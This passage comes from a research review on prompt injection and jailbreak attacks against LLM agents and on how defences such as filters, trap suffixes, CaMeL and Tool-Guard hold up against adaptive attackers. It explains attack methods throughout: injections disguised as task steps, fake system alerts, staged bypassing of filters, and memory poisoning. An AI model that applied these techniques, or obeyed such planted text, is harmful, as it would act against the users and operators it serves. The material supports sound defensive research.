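An instruction in the system message to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's harm score under the template from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude's from 68.7% to 29.4%, while Mistral's stayed near 80%. But the researchers had tuned the template without that instruction, and an attacker who knew about it could revise the template.

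The tasks are all in English, the user can send only one message, and the fake tools make the work easier than it would be in reality. The scores measure willingness and basic competence, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent could obtain a false passport for someone.

### Gradients against natural-language search

Hofer and colleagues published the most direct comparison of the two kinds of attack on agents in June 2026. They paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each AgentDojo environment, making 20 pairs per environment and 80 in all. For each pair, they ran each search method four times from different starting points and tested every resulting injection six times, for a total of 1,920 agent runs per method. The agents had no protection beyond the model's own training.

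GCG used gradients from the open models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, each with about 4 billion parameters. In TAP, the natural-language search, GPT-5 wrote the injections and GPT-5-mini scored the agent's responses. Each method had a single-task version, for one known user request, and a universal version, which was one piece of text that could be placed around any goal. The search optimised the universal text on 18 sample pairs from three of the environments, and Travel was held out to test it in an unfamiliar environment.

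| Attack | Qwen3-4B, single-task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, single-task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1%, transferred | under 1%, transferred |

The Qwen columns are the fairer comparison because both methods worked on the target directly. TAP succeeded nearly twice as often, although it had access only to the agent's responses while GCG used the model's weights. The GPT-5 comparison is less fair because TAP could query GPT-5 and revise its text after each failure, whereas the researchers took the GCG strings from small open models and tried them on GPT-5 unchanged.

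Universal TAP did almost as well on Travel as elsewhere when the target was Qwen3-4B. On GPT-5 it succeeded in none of the Travel cases, so on that model the attack seems to depend on features of the three training environments. Even on Qwen, universal GCG's success rate fell more than TAP's on unfamiliar tasks.

The researchers didn't run TAP on Gemma because they found no way to serve that model with tool calls. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen did, but it also completed fewer of the users' tasks, so it may have resisted partly because it was less capable.

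### What the gap depends on

TAP does not need the target model's weights, but it does need a capable attacker model. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the injections, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of universal GCG's 24.1%. Single-task TAP fell only to 36.6%, still well ahead of GCG. Writing one injection that works across many tasks seems to require a much more capable attacker model than writing one for a known task. An attacker who can only use a weak model might therefore do better with GCG for universal attacks.

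The attacker model's own safety training also interfered with the attack. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, about 47% were at first empty or contained a refusal. A few included a warning to the agent that the text was malicious and shouldn't be trusted. Changes to the attacker's instructions and the scoring reduced these failures to about 23%.

GCG's problem may lie more in the search as a whole than in its gradients. In one experiment on the Slack and Workspace tasks, Hofer and colleagues changed only how GCG proposes replacement tokens, choosing them at random instead of by gradient. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so computing gradients brought no visible benefit. Both versions kept whichever candidate gave the lowest loss, which meant the attacker still needed the model's probabilities. The researchers think the loss changes too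 erratically from one string to the next for the gradient to be a good guide.

Testing attacks on agents also involves practical constraints that a chat test can avoid. GCG optimises tokens, but an attacker plants text, and the agent's software may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. They also allowed only ordinary keyboard characters, so that the string would pass undamaged through the formats tools use. Both rules shrink the set of strings the search can use.

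GCG's budget for a single-task run was about four-fifths of that in the original experiments, so the search wasn't unusually short. More steps might still narrow the gap, but nobody has shown by how much. The study covers 80 pairs and two small open models because each search takes so much compute. TAP took about 36 minutes for one known task, less than half as long as GCG, and 2.4 hours for the universal version, about a ninth as long as GCG.

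TAP led in every environment except Workspace, where universal GCG matched or beat it. Hofer and colleagues suggest that office tasks are more structured, which would suit a search over tokens and leave less room for persuasion. They didn't test this, and there are at least two other explanations. The result could be chance, since each environment had only 20 pairs and a single pair changes the success rate by five percentage points. Hofer and colleagues also chose the placement of the GCG tokens by testing on Workspace tasks, where success ranged from about 3% to about 14% depending on placement, and then used the best placement everywhere. That could have favoured GCG in Workspace.

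Attack success differed between environments even before any optimisation. A bare instruction to carry out the attacker's goal worked on Qwen about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in Banking, but almost never in Workspace or Travel. Single-task TAP succeeded about 67% of the time in Slack. An average over the four environments therefore depends heavily on how many cases come from each.

Mia and colleagues found a wider gap when they sent 50 AdvBench requests to an undefended agent whose answers came from Llama-3.1-8B. TAP succeeded on 40% and GCG on none. These were jailbreaks, with the harm in the final answer. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that, on the same model, optimisation suited to agents succeeded on 75.0% of AgentHarm tasks, against 37.5% for plain GCG. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the rates were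 49% and 30%. The AgentHarm gap was smaller on Ministral-8B, at 99.4% to 89.2%. A rate of zero for GCG may therefore reflect how it was run more than what token-level attacks can do.

### How each attack reaches the agent's decision

GCG's tokens make the agent more likely to begin its response by saying that it will carry out the attacker's instruction. The tokens don't need to mean anything for this to work, although one successful string happened to contain a fragment that looks like a promise to send an email.

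TAP's injections change what the agent takes the text to be. Some present the attacker's goal as an order, for example in a fake system alert or with a false notice that the earlier context has ended. These orders worked well on Qwen3-4B and don't depend on the user's task, which would explain why universal TAP carried over so easily to Travel.

Injected text phrased as commands mostly failed against GPT-5, and the injections that worked looked like part of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to handle a bill, and the attacker's payment details appeared as the bill's remittance instructions. GPT-5 flagged the account number as possibly wrong and requested confirmation, but it still put the attacker's details in the payment. In another, the injected text described a harmful deletion as a step required before the agent could create the user's calendar event.

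An agent has to read such details to do its job. A user who asks it to pay a bill wants it to act on the details in the bill, so the agent has no general rule for separating the attacker's account number from a genuine one. It would need to know the supplier's real account number.

Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because the agent stopped to ask a question, even when the injection told it not to, and the attacker couldn't answer. An agent that runs unattended and has to guess might lose that protection.

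Hofer and colleagues drew the distinction between orders and disguised steps from reading successful attacks. They didn't take one injection and vary only its framing, so their evidence is weaker than Wei and colleagues' paired controls for chat models. Yin and colleagues found the same shift with a different method. They trained a small model to write injections, rewarding it only for success and suggesting no strategy beyond sounding authoritative and urgent. In the example they print, the version trained against the older GPT-4o-mini ordered the agent to drop the user's task, while the version trained against GPT-5.6 Terra kept the user's task and added the attacker's action as an extra step.

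### Transfer between models

Hofer and colleagues tested how well GCG's strings transfer between models by running attacks they had optimised on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and kept only attacks that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the source model's rates are higher here than in the main results.

| Target | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
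| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Attack transfer depended more on model family than on model size. The attacks worked more than a fifth of the time on the largest Qwen models, which have almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model, but nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. Within the family, universal attacks lost less of their effectiveness than single-task ones, perhaps because a string that has to work on many tasks relies less on the quirks of any one task.

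The suffixes were optimised on a single 4-billion-parameter model, so the result is limited evidence about transfer in general. Zou and colleagues had some success on GPT-4 with suffixes optimised on several models at once, and Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that doing the same might have helped them. They also leave open whether attacks will transfer better from open models closer to the frontier.

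Readable attacks seem to transfer better between models. Yin and colleagues trained an attack writer against GPT-5.6 Terra, then tested it on other models. A single attempt succeeded 71.4% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-flash, 21.4% on GPT-6 Luna, 14.2% on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 7.7% on GLM-5.3-flash and 6.6% on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Before training, the same writer scored at or near zero on all five. The trained writer did worst on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra's most robust sibling, at 2.9%.

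The two transfer results aren't a controlled comparison. Yin and colleagues' attacker had learned from a strong commercial model and wrote a new injection for every case with the user's task in view, so it transferred a way of writing injections, whereas Hofer and colleagues transferred fixed strings.

### Harm before the final answer

AgentDojo checks an agent's actions, but many jailbreak tests on agents still grade only the final answer. To measure how much this can miss, Mia and colleagues built an agent in which Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final answer. They gave it harmful requests from AgentHarm and had GPT-5-mini judge the intermediate stages as well as the answer.

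The tests used attacks aimed at different parts of the agent. TRACE breaks a harmful task into smaller steps and mostly affects planning. MINJA plants content in the agent's memory for the agent to retrieve later. The table also gives the results of each attack against Self-Eval, a defence that screens the final response.

| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe planning | Unsafe memory |
|---|---|---|---|
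| No attack | 13.46% | 26.00% | – |
| TRACE | 11.54% | 91.49% | – |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.62% | – |
| MINJA | 17.31% | – | 93.18% |
| MINJA with Self-Eval | 0% | – | 95.65% |

TRACE more than triples unsafe planning, but the rate of harmful final answers falls slightly, apparently from 7 of 52 tasks to 6. Checking only final answers would therefore miss the effect on planning. With Self-Eval switched on, the agent gives no harmful final answers, yet over 93% of its plans or memories remain unsafe.

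How much this matters depends on what the agent does between the plan and the answer. If it has already sent an email, filtering its closing message is too late to prevent that. Poisoned memory can also affect later conversations, which a test of one answer would not detect. An unsafe plan that the agent doesn't carry out may do no harm.

The tool measurements are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini marked 75% of the task-related tool use as unsafe before any attack, and TRACE lowered the figure to 68%. The requests were themselves harmful, so a search on the topic may have been enough for GPT-5-mini to label the tool use unsafe. The stage-by-stage labels also come from a model judge rather than a mechanical check like AgentDojo's, and the agent ran on small models. The evidence for a gap between answers and plans is strong in this set-up, but the size of the gap in a commercial agent is unknown.

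### One attempt and ten

An attacker can usually try more than once. In AgentHarm, taking the best of five attempts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average harm score under the jailbreak template from 65.1% to 79.7%. How much repetition helps depends on how the chance of success varies across cases, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with chat models. Yin and colleagues' results on GPT-5.6 Terra show how large this effect can be with agents.

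They used AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark in the style of AgentDojo with 560 cases about GitHub, shopping and daily life. Their attack writer produced ten injections for each case. On average, one injection succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every case had exactly that chance and the attempts were independent, the share of cases that fell at least once in ten tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.183)^10 ≈ 0.87

The measured share was 45.0%.

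The calculation is wrong because it assumes an injection is equally likely to succeed on every case. Let s be the probability that one injection succeeds on a particular case. The one-try rate is the average of s over all the cases, and the ten-try rate is the average of 1 − (1 − s)^10. Whenever s varies, the ten-try rate is lower than the calculation predicts, because extra tries are unnecessary on cases where the attack would have succeeded without them and rarely help on cases where s is near zero.

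Suppose that an attack succeeds 40% of the time on 45% of the cases and never on the rest. One try per case then succeeds on 18% of cases (0.45 × 0.40). Ten tries break almost all of the vulnerable cases, or about 45% of the total. This invented split reproduces both measured figures, though the real cases probably range more smoothly from easy to nearly impossible.

The results for each domain show some of the variation. The third column gives the success rate expected from ten independent tries if every case in the domain had the same chance of success.

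| Domain | One try | Ten tries, equal chances | Ten tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 29.2% | 97% | 58.3% |
| Daily life | 17.9% | 86% | 45.0% |
| Shopping | 7.9% | 56% | 31.7% |
| All cases | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |

Averaging the three domain predictions gives about 80%, so differences between the domains explain only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap comes from differences between cases within a domain. An attack may be easier when the attacker's action fits naturally into what the user asked for.

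A better attacker could exceed the 45.0% by breaking cases that resisted all ten injections. Those injections all came from the same trained model, which didn't learn from its failures between tries, so a case that resisted one attempt was likely to resist the next. On Muse Spark 1.2, the injection-writing model trained against GPT-5.6 Terra broke 35.5% of cases in ten tries. After further training against Muse, it broke 82.3%.

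The same effect explains an odd result in Hofer and colleagues' tests on GPT-5. Single-task and universal TAP had almost identical average success rates, 4.5% and 4.7%. But over four separate attempts, the single-task attack broke about 14% of the task pairs at least once, while the universal attack broke 30%. The single-task attack succeeded on fewer pairs but broke those more reliably.

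## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

The agents that Hofer and colleagues tested had no protection beyond the model's own training. Developers often add other defences, and the inventors of a new defence usually test it by replaying a fixed set of published attacks. Replay takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it gives little evidence of how the defence performs against an attacker who adapts, and the defence's training data may include some of the attacks.

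Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, both by replaying AgentDojo's standard injection and by running an adaptive search. The standard injection never worked, while the search found a working injection in 75% of cases. A useless filter placed in front of GPT-5 Mini would therefore have scored perfectly if tested only by replaying the standard injection.

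### Twelve defences, each with its own attacker

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other organisations took 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, regardless of effort, so they assumed, as security researchers usually do, that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power.

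All their attackers repeatedly proposed text, scored the system's response and wrote new text from the best attempts. The gradient attacker was GCG, set up as in the original paper. The search attacker was an evolutionary program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case.

The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It was given the part of each paper that describes the defence. It ran 32 sessions per case, with five attempts in each, and received the defended system's response after every attempt. Training adjusted its weights to favour attempts that had scored well. The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

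| Defence | Method | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a gradient search has optimised | Gradients | 96% |
| RPO | As above | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
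| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
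| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | Search | 95% |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for Meta SecAlign. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attacker reached 96% in the same environment. Geisler and colleagues had already reached a 50% success rate against Circuit Breakers by giving GCG a better objective, and the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it on every request.

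The table doesn't rank the defences, because the attackers and the tests differ from row to row. RPO and Circuit Breakers faced harmful requests from HarmBench, while most of the others faced injections in AgentDojo. Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, such as spotting spam, when it had been instructed to do something else, such as judging sentiment. This isn't a success rate in the usual sense.

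### How the attacks got through

The successful attacks exploited what each defence overlooked. Prompt sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so it did not stop an injection that presented the attacker's action as a step the task required. Hofer and colleagues saw the same kind of injection succeed against GPT-5. Against defences that rely on training, the attacker often imitated messages from the system. Against filters, it wrote notes that read like ordinary office business, and a filter strict enough to flag those would also flag many genuine notes.

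MELON's comparison run depends on the attacker not knowing about it. Without that knowledge, the search attacker still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, because some of its injections happened to work only in the real run. Once it knew the design, it wrote injections whose instructions changed with the agent's task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Automated attackers can also exploit flaws in the scoring. In the StruQ test, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

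The results for two of the models show how much the underlying model matters and how the defences affect task completion. The search used 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Workspace environments, while the task-completion figures cover the whole benchmark.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: user tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: attack success | GPT-5 Mini: user tasks completed |
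|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |

With PIGuard, 71% of the attacks on Gemini succeeded, the lowest rate for that model. But the agent also completed barely half as many of the user's tasks as it did without a defence, which may explain some of the reduction in successful attacks. Protect AI's filter reduced the number of completed tasks just as much, and 90% of the attacks still succeeded.

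Spotlighting looks useful on GPT-5 Mini, where it has no downside and attack success is 28 points lower. The search ran only once per case, though, and Nasr and colleagues say results vary a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini with any of the defences, but they didn't test this.

The search needed few queries to find its first working injection, with a median of 13 against undefended Gemini and 46 against PIGuard. These medians exclude the cases where it never found one.

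The study provides less evidence about gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested GCG only against RPO, where it did about as well as reinforcement learning. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. Readable attacks broke the other 11 defences, but GCG might have broken some of them too.

### People against automated search

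People and the search attacker both tried the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. The search attacker succeeded in 69% of them, and the people collectively succeeded in all 29.

Part of the gap arises because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, each starting afresh, while the automated search had a single run with no restarts. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75% of them, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Participants could also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so their individual scores are only a rough guide to skill.

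The competition also recorded how often single submissions succeeded. On one office task, MELON cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, so a defence that somebody eventually breaks can still stop most casual attempts. With Spotlighting, however, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 43.7%, compared with 28.8% without it. Each comparison used one task, and different people may have attempted the two versions, so the increase doesn't prove that Spotlighting made the model more vulnerable.

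### Filters and traps for odd strings

A gibberish suffix has an obvious weakness, which is that it doesn't look like language. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks any text above a threshold.

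Because the formula averages over the whole text, ordinary words can hide a strange string. Suppose normal prose has a perplexity of 20 and a GCG suffix alone has one of 5,000. A 20-token request followed by a 20-token suffix scores about 316, which stands out. If 380 tokens of normal prose come before the same suffix, the whole text scores about 26. A filter can measure short stretches separately, but an agent's tool results are full of account numbers, code and web addresses, which would probably score high too.

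*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter as one of eight defences. Without a defence, GCG and TAP each succeeded about 57% of the time on the five open models that both attacked. The filter cut GCG's rate to 9%, while TAP's average over all nine models stayed at 65%.

The threshold and the target model affect how well a perplexity filter works. In *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set. The filter then caught only 38% of the GCG prompts written for Llama 3 8B and none of the prompts from eight other attacks.

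Another defence tries to interfere with the search for a suffix. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, retrain a model so that a chosen set of rare tokens acts as bait. GCG and similar methods look for a suffix with a low loss. For a random suffix S and a version S′ that contains a trap token, one part of the training minimises

max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + 0.42)

where L is the attacker's loss. If L(S) is 2.40 and L(S′) is 2.10, the result is 0.12, so training continues to push the two apart until the trap version is lower by at least 0.42. A second part of the training keeps the loss for trap suffixes from falling far enough to produce a harmful answer. A third makes the gradient point towards the trap tokens. The search should then settle on a suffix that looks promising to the attacker but fails, or succeed with a suffix that contains recognisable tokens.

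Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three open models. In their results table, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. (Their abstract gives "below 0.01%", which seems to confuse a proportion of 0.01 with a percentage.) The 1% counts a successful jailbreak as a failure if the suffix contains a trap token. Of the 1,500 attempts (100 requests for each attack on each model), 124, or about 8%, produced a harmful answer. The traps identified 109 of these, but this prevents harm only if another part of the system then blocks the answer.

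Other details of the test favour the defence. Du and colleagues appear to have drawn the training and test requests from the same list of 100. AutoDAN, the readable attack in their set, stops when a reply contains no refusal phrase, and they trained the model to give harmless replies without such phrases when it encounters a trap. Between 96% and 100% of AutoDAN's apparent successes were false, and an attacker with a better way to judge success would have kept searching.

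Du and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knew all the trap tokens and avoided them. GCG failed on all 25 requests they tried with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with a 28% success rate on that model without the defence. This is encouraging, but it covers one attack on one model. They didn't test TAP or role-play, neither of which uses the token search that the traps disrupt.

### Filters that judge meaning

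Fluent attacks need a filter that can judge what a text is asking for. *JailbreakRadar* shows which attacks are hardest for such filters to detect. The random-search attack in the table combines a hand-written template with an optimised suffix, and DrAttack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The figures are averages over five open models for GCG and AutoDAN and over nine models for the other attacks.

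| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| Random search | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

When no defence was used, random search was the strongest attack. The perplexity filter missed it, probably because its long template lowered the prompt's average perplexity. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped it completely. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built on existing templates are easy to recognise because they resemble one another. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack produce new wording for each request, and Prompt Guard barely affected them.

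The success rates include answers to some fairly mild requests. Without any attack, the models answered 42% of the 160 test questions, and 94% of those in one category, concealing the use of AI. So some of the attacks that got past all eight defences may have obtained answers the models would have given to a plain question. Chu and colleagues also don't report adapting any of the attacks to the defences, so a determined attacker might succeed more than 19% of the time.

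In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), Xin, Chen and colleagues tested six filters against ten attacks, not including GCG. They filtered both the input and the output, so an attack succeeded only if the filter passed the prompt, the model gave a harmful answer and the filter passed the answer. They concluded that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

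That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a filter that blocks everything also detects every attack. Xin and colleagues tested the filters on plain harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same topics, such as one about the history of bomb technology.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
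| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 s |
| OpenAI's o3 as a judge | 99% | 14% | 7.22 s |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless request in this study, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The filter of the same name barely affected TAP in *JailbreakRadar*, and it let through 94% of TAP's prompts in tests by Wang and colleagues. The results probably differ because PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and the researchers may have counted different labels as alarms. Anyone who installs it also has to decide which labels to count.

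The harmless requests in this test are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the filters would probably raise fewer false alarms in everyday use. The o3 judge also costs about one US cent per request, which adds up when an agent makes many calls per task.

Xin and colleagues then let the attacker adapt. Ordinary TAP counts an attempt as successful when its judge gives the answer the top score. In the adaptive version, the answer also had to pass OpenAI's moderation filter, so TAP kept searching when the filter blocked an answer. The target was Mistral-7B, a model with weak safety training.

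| Condition | Attack success | Average search rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% | – |
| Filter, ordinary TAP | 28.4% | 2.03 |
| Filter, adaptive TAP | 88.3% | 3.42 |

Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaks meaningfully harder. The added difficulty in this test was fairly small, since attackers regained most of the success they had lost to the filter with fewer than one and a half extra rounds on average. A stronger filter might have held up better, since the moderation service missed almost a quarter of harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

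Filters that reason before they decide do better against single prompts. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, GuardReasoner, which first writes an analysis of the prompt, reduced TAP's success rate from 13% to 3%. TAP ran against the filtered system, so it could respond to the filter. GuardReasoner did not reduce the success rate of X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan and refine an attack over a conversation. That rate was 91% without a filter and 92% with GuardReasoner, and the best of the 13 guardrail set-ups only lowered it to 64%. GuardReasoner was also among the slowest and used the most memory.

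### What layers add

Combining defences helps most when the filters make different mistakes. In *JailbreakRadar*, no single defence reduced TAP's success rate below 35%, but all eight together reduced it to 19%. A perplexity filter adds little against fluent text, but it takes little compute and catches gibberish that a filter for meaning might let through. Detectors that use a model's activations, such as SALO, could add another signal if the defender has the model's weights.

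Combining filters also increases false alarms. If the errors of LlamaGuard, the moderation service and o3 were independent, using all three would block about 23% of the harmless requests in the test by Xin and colleagues. The filters' errors probably overlap, which would lower the total, but a second filter would then also catch less of what the first one missed.

Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got through combinations of filters. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Research presented at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026 found that staged attacks can defeat a layered system by dealing with its layers one at a time. This is easier if the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt.

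### Checks and limits outside the model

Many security researchers instead conclude from these failures that if an attacker can eventually manipulate both a model and the model that guards it, safety shouldn't depend on the judgement of either. When code checks a reply or a tool call against a fixed rule, an attacker can't use a prompt to make it ignore the rule.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a simple version of this idea. Most of them work at Swept AI, a company that sells AI security testing, and one is at the University of Michigan. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a system message. An attacker built on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to extract the secrets from a second copy of Gemini, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. The researchers had switched off Gemini's built-in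 safety filters.

They ran each defence until the attacker obtained a nearly complete leak or reached 500 rounds.

| Defence | Rounds before a nearly complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the input with fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system message | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority for the system's instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
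| Output check in application code | None in 500 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 |

The result of a test depends as much on its length as on the defence. After 25 rounds, the attacker had extracted only a fragment of the instructions from the prompt with rules at both ends. Each defence that failed leaked almost nothing for many rounds, then leaked the secrets in a single round.

The output check blocked any reply that contained part of the system message, and nothing leaked in further runs of 500 rounds. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, but the six runs they describe (three with the check alone and three with every defence) would add up to 30,000.

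The count of zero leaks is less impressive than the number of attacks suggests, because the check blocks exact copies of the protected text and the scoring counts only exact copies as leaks. A reply that spelled the token backwards or encoded it in Base64 could pass the check and go uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a second check for disguised leaks.

The paper's own data also count against its claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With all the defences except the output check running together, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. The highest leak score was 0.10, and revealing one secret scores 0.30, so no attack revealed a secret. The weaker defences together held for 500 rounds, at least in this one run.

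The output check suits the problem of leaked secrets because the developer knows in advance exactly what must not appear, whereas no list of strings could cover every harmful answer to a chat user. Deep and colleagues also recommend a simpler fix for secrets, which is to keep the credential in a separate service so that the model never sees it and can't leak it.

Fixed rules can apply to an agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL. One model writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts values from outside text. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against a policy.

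In the example of the calendar entry with a planted instruction, the user asked who was coming to an event. The plan would contain steps to read the entry and answer, and no text in the entry could add a step that sends an email. The bill in Hofer and colleagues' tests is harder to defend against because paying it is part of the user's plan, and the attacker's account number arrives as a value, not an instruction. Only the policy can stop that payment, for example by requiring the user to confirm any new payee.

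Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study because their attacks were certain to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. The 12 defences they broke therefore don't include the kind most likely to have withstood the attacks. Five of the researchers also co-wrote the CaMeL paper, but the study did attack StruQ, which one of them had co-written. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't decide its next step from what it reads, so it suits fewer tasks, and the researchers say that this makes it noticeably less useful. They recommend testing such defences on tasks where the plan depends partly on outside text.

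Tool-Guard, introduced in *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is meant to recover that flexibility. It is designed for attacks hidden in tool descriptions, which tell an agent what each tool does. For example, an attacker changes the description of a backup tool to say that account details must be emailed to a certain address before any transfer. The agent may then send the email without ever using the backup tool.

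Before the agent runs a tool call, a model checks that the call fits the user's task and that details such as recipients come from the user or from earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list. From then on, the agent plans each step twice, once for each list, and sees only that list's tool descriptions each time. The poisoned description of the backup tool then can't influence how the agent uses the email tool, and both tools remain available.

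Shi and colleagues used PAIR and TAP, with full knowledge of the defence's design, to rewrite the poisoned descriptions. On GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut PAIR's success rate from 15.5% to 2.1% and TAP's from 13.4% to zero. The undefended rates were already low, so there was limited room for improvement. Runs with the defence used about 1.4 times as many tokens as runs without it and took 3.7 times as long.

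With the checks but no separate planning, GPT-4o fell for 2.1% of attacks, the same as with the full system, but completed 56% of the users' tasks instead of 72%. The checks therefore stop the attacks, while separate planning helps the agent complete more tasks. The checks rely on a model's judgement, and adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten safeguards of this kind. Here the checking model never sees the poisoned descriptions, so the attacker cannot address it directly. But it does read earlier tool results, and the adaptive tests changed only the descriptions. An attacker who also controlled an email or web page that the agent reads could try to make a malicious recipient look legitimate there.

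## Public competitions and developers' own tests

The people who together broke all 29 scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' study were entrants in a public competition that pays prizes for successful attacks. Hundreds of entrants try more ideas than one research team would, and the prize money keeps many of them trying after their first failures. The agents they attack have realistic jobs, such as looking up medical records or reviewing code. Entrants have black-box access, meaning they type into a web page and read what the agent does.

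These conditions favour readable attacks. An entrant could paste in a GCG suffix made on an open model, but couldn't compute gradients on the target. In both of the large agent competitions described below, the organisers also hid the models' names, so entrants wouldn't have known which open model to optimise on. The results are therefore evidence about attacks that people write, and don't show whether gradient attacks would have done better or worse.

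### What "near 100%" counted in 2025

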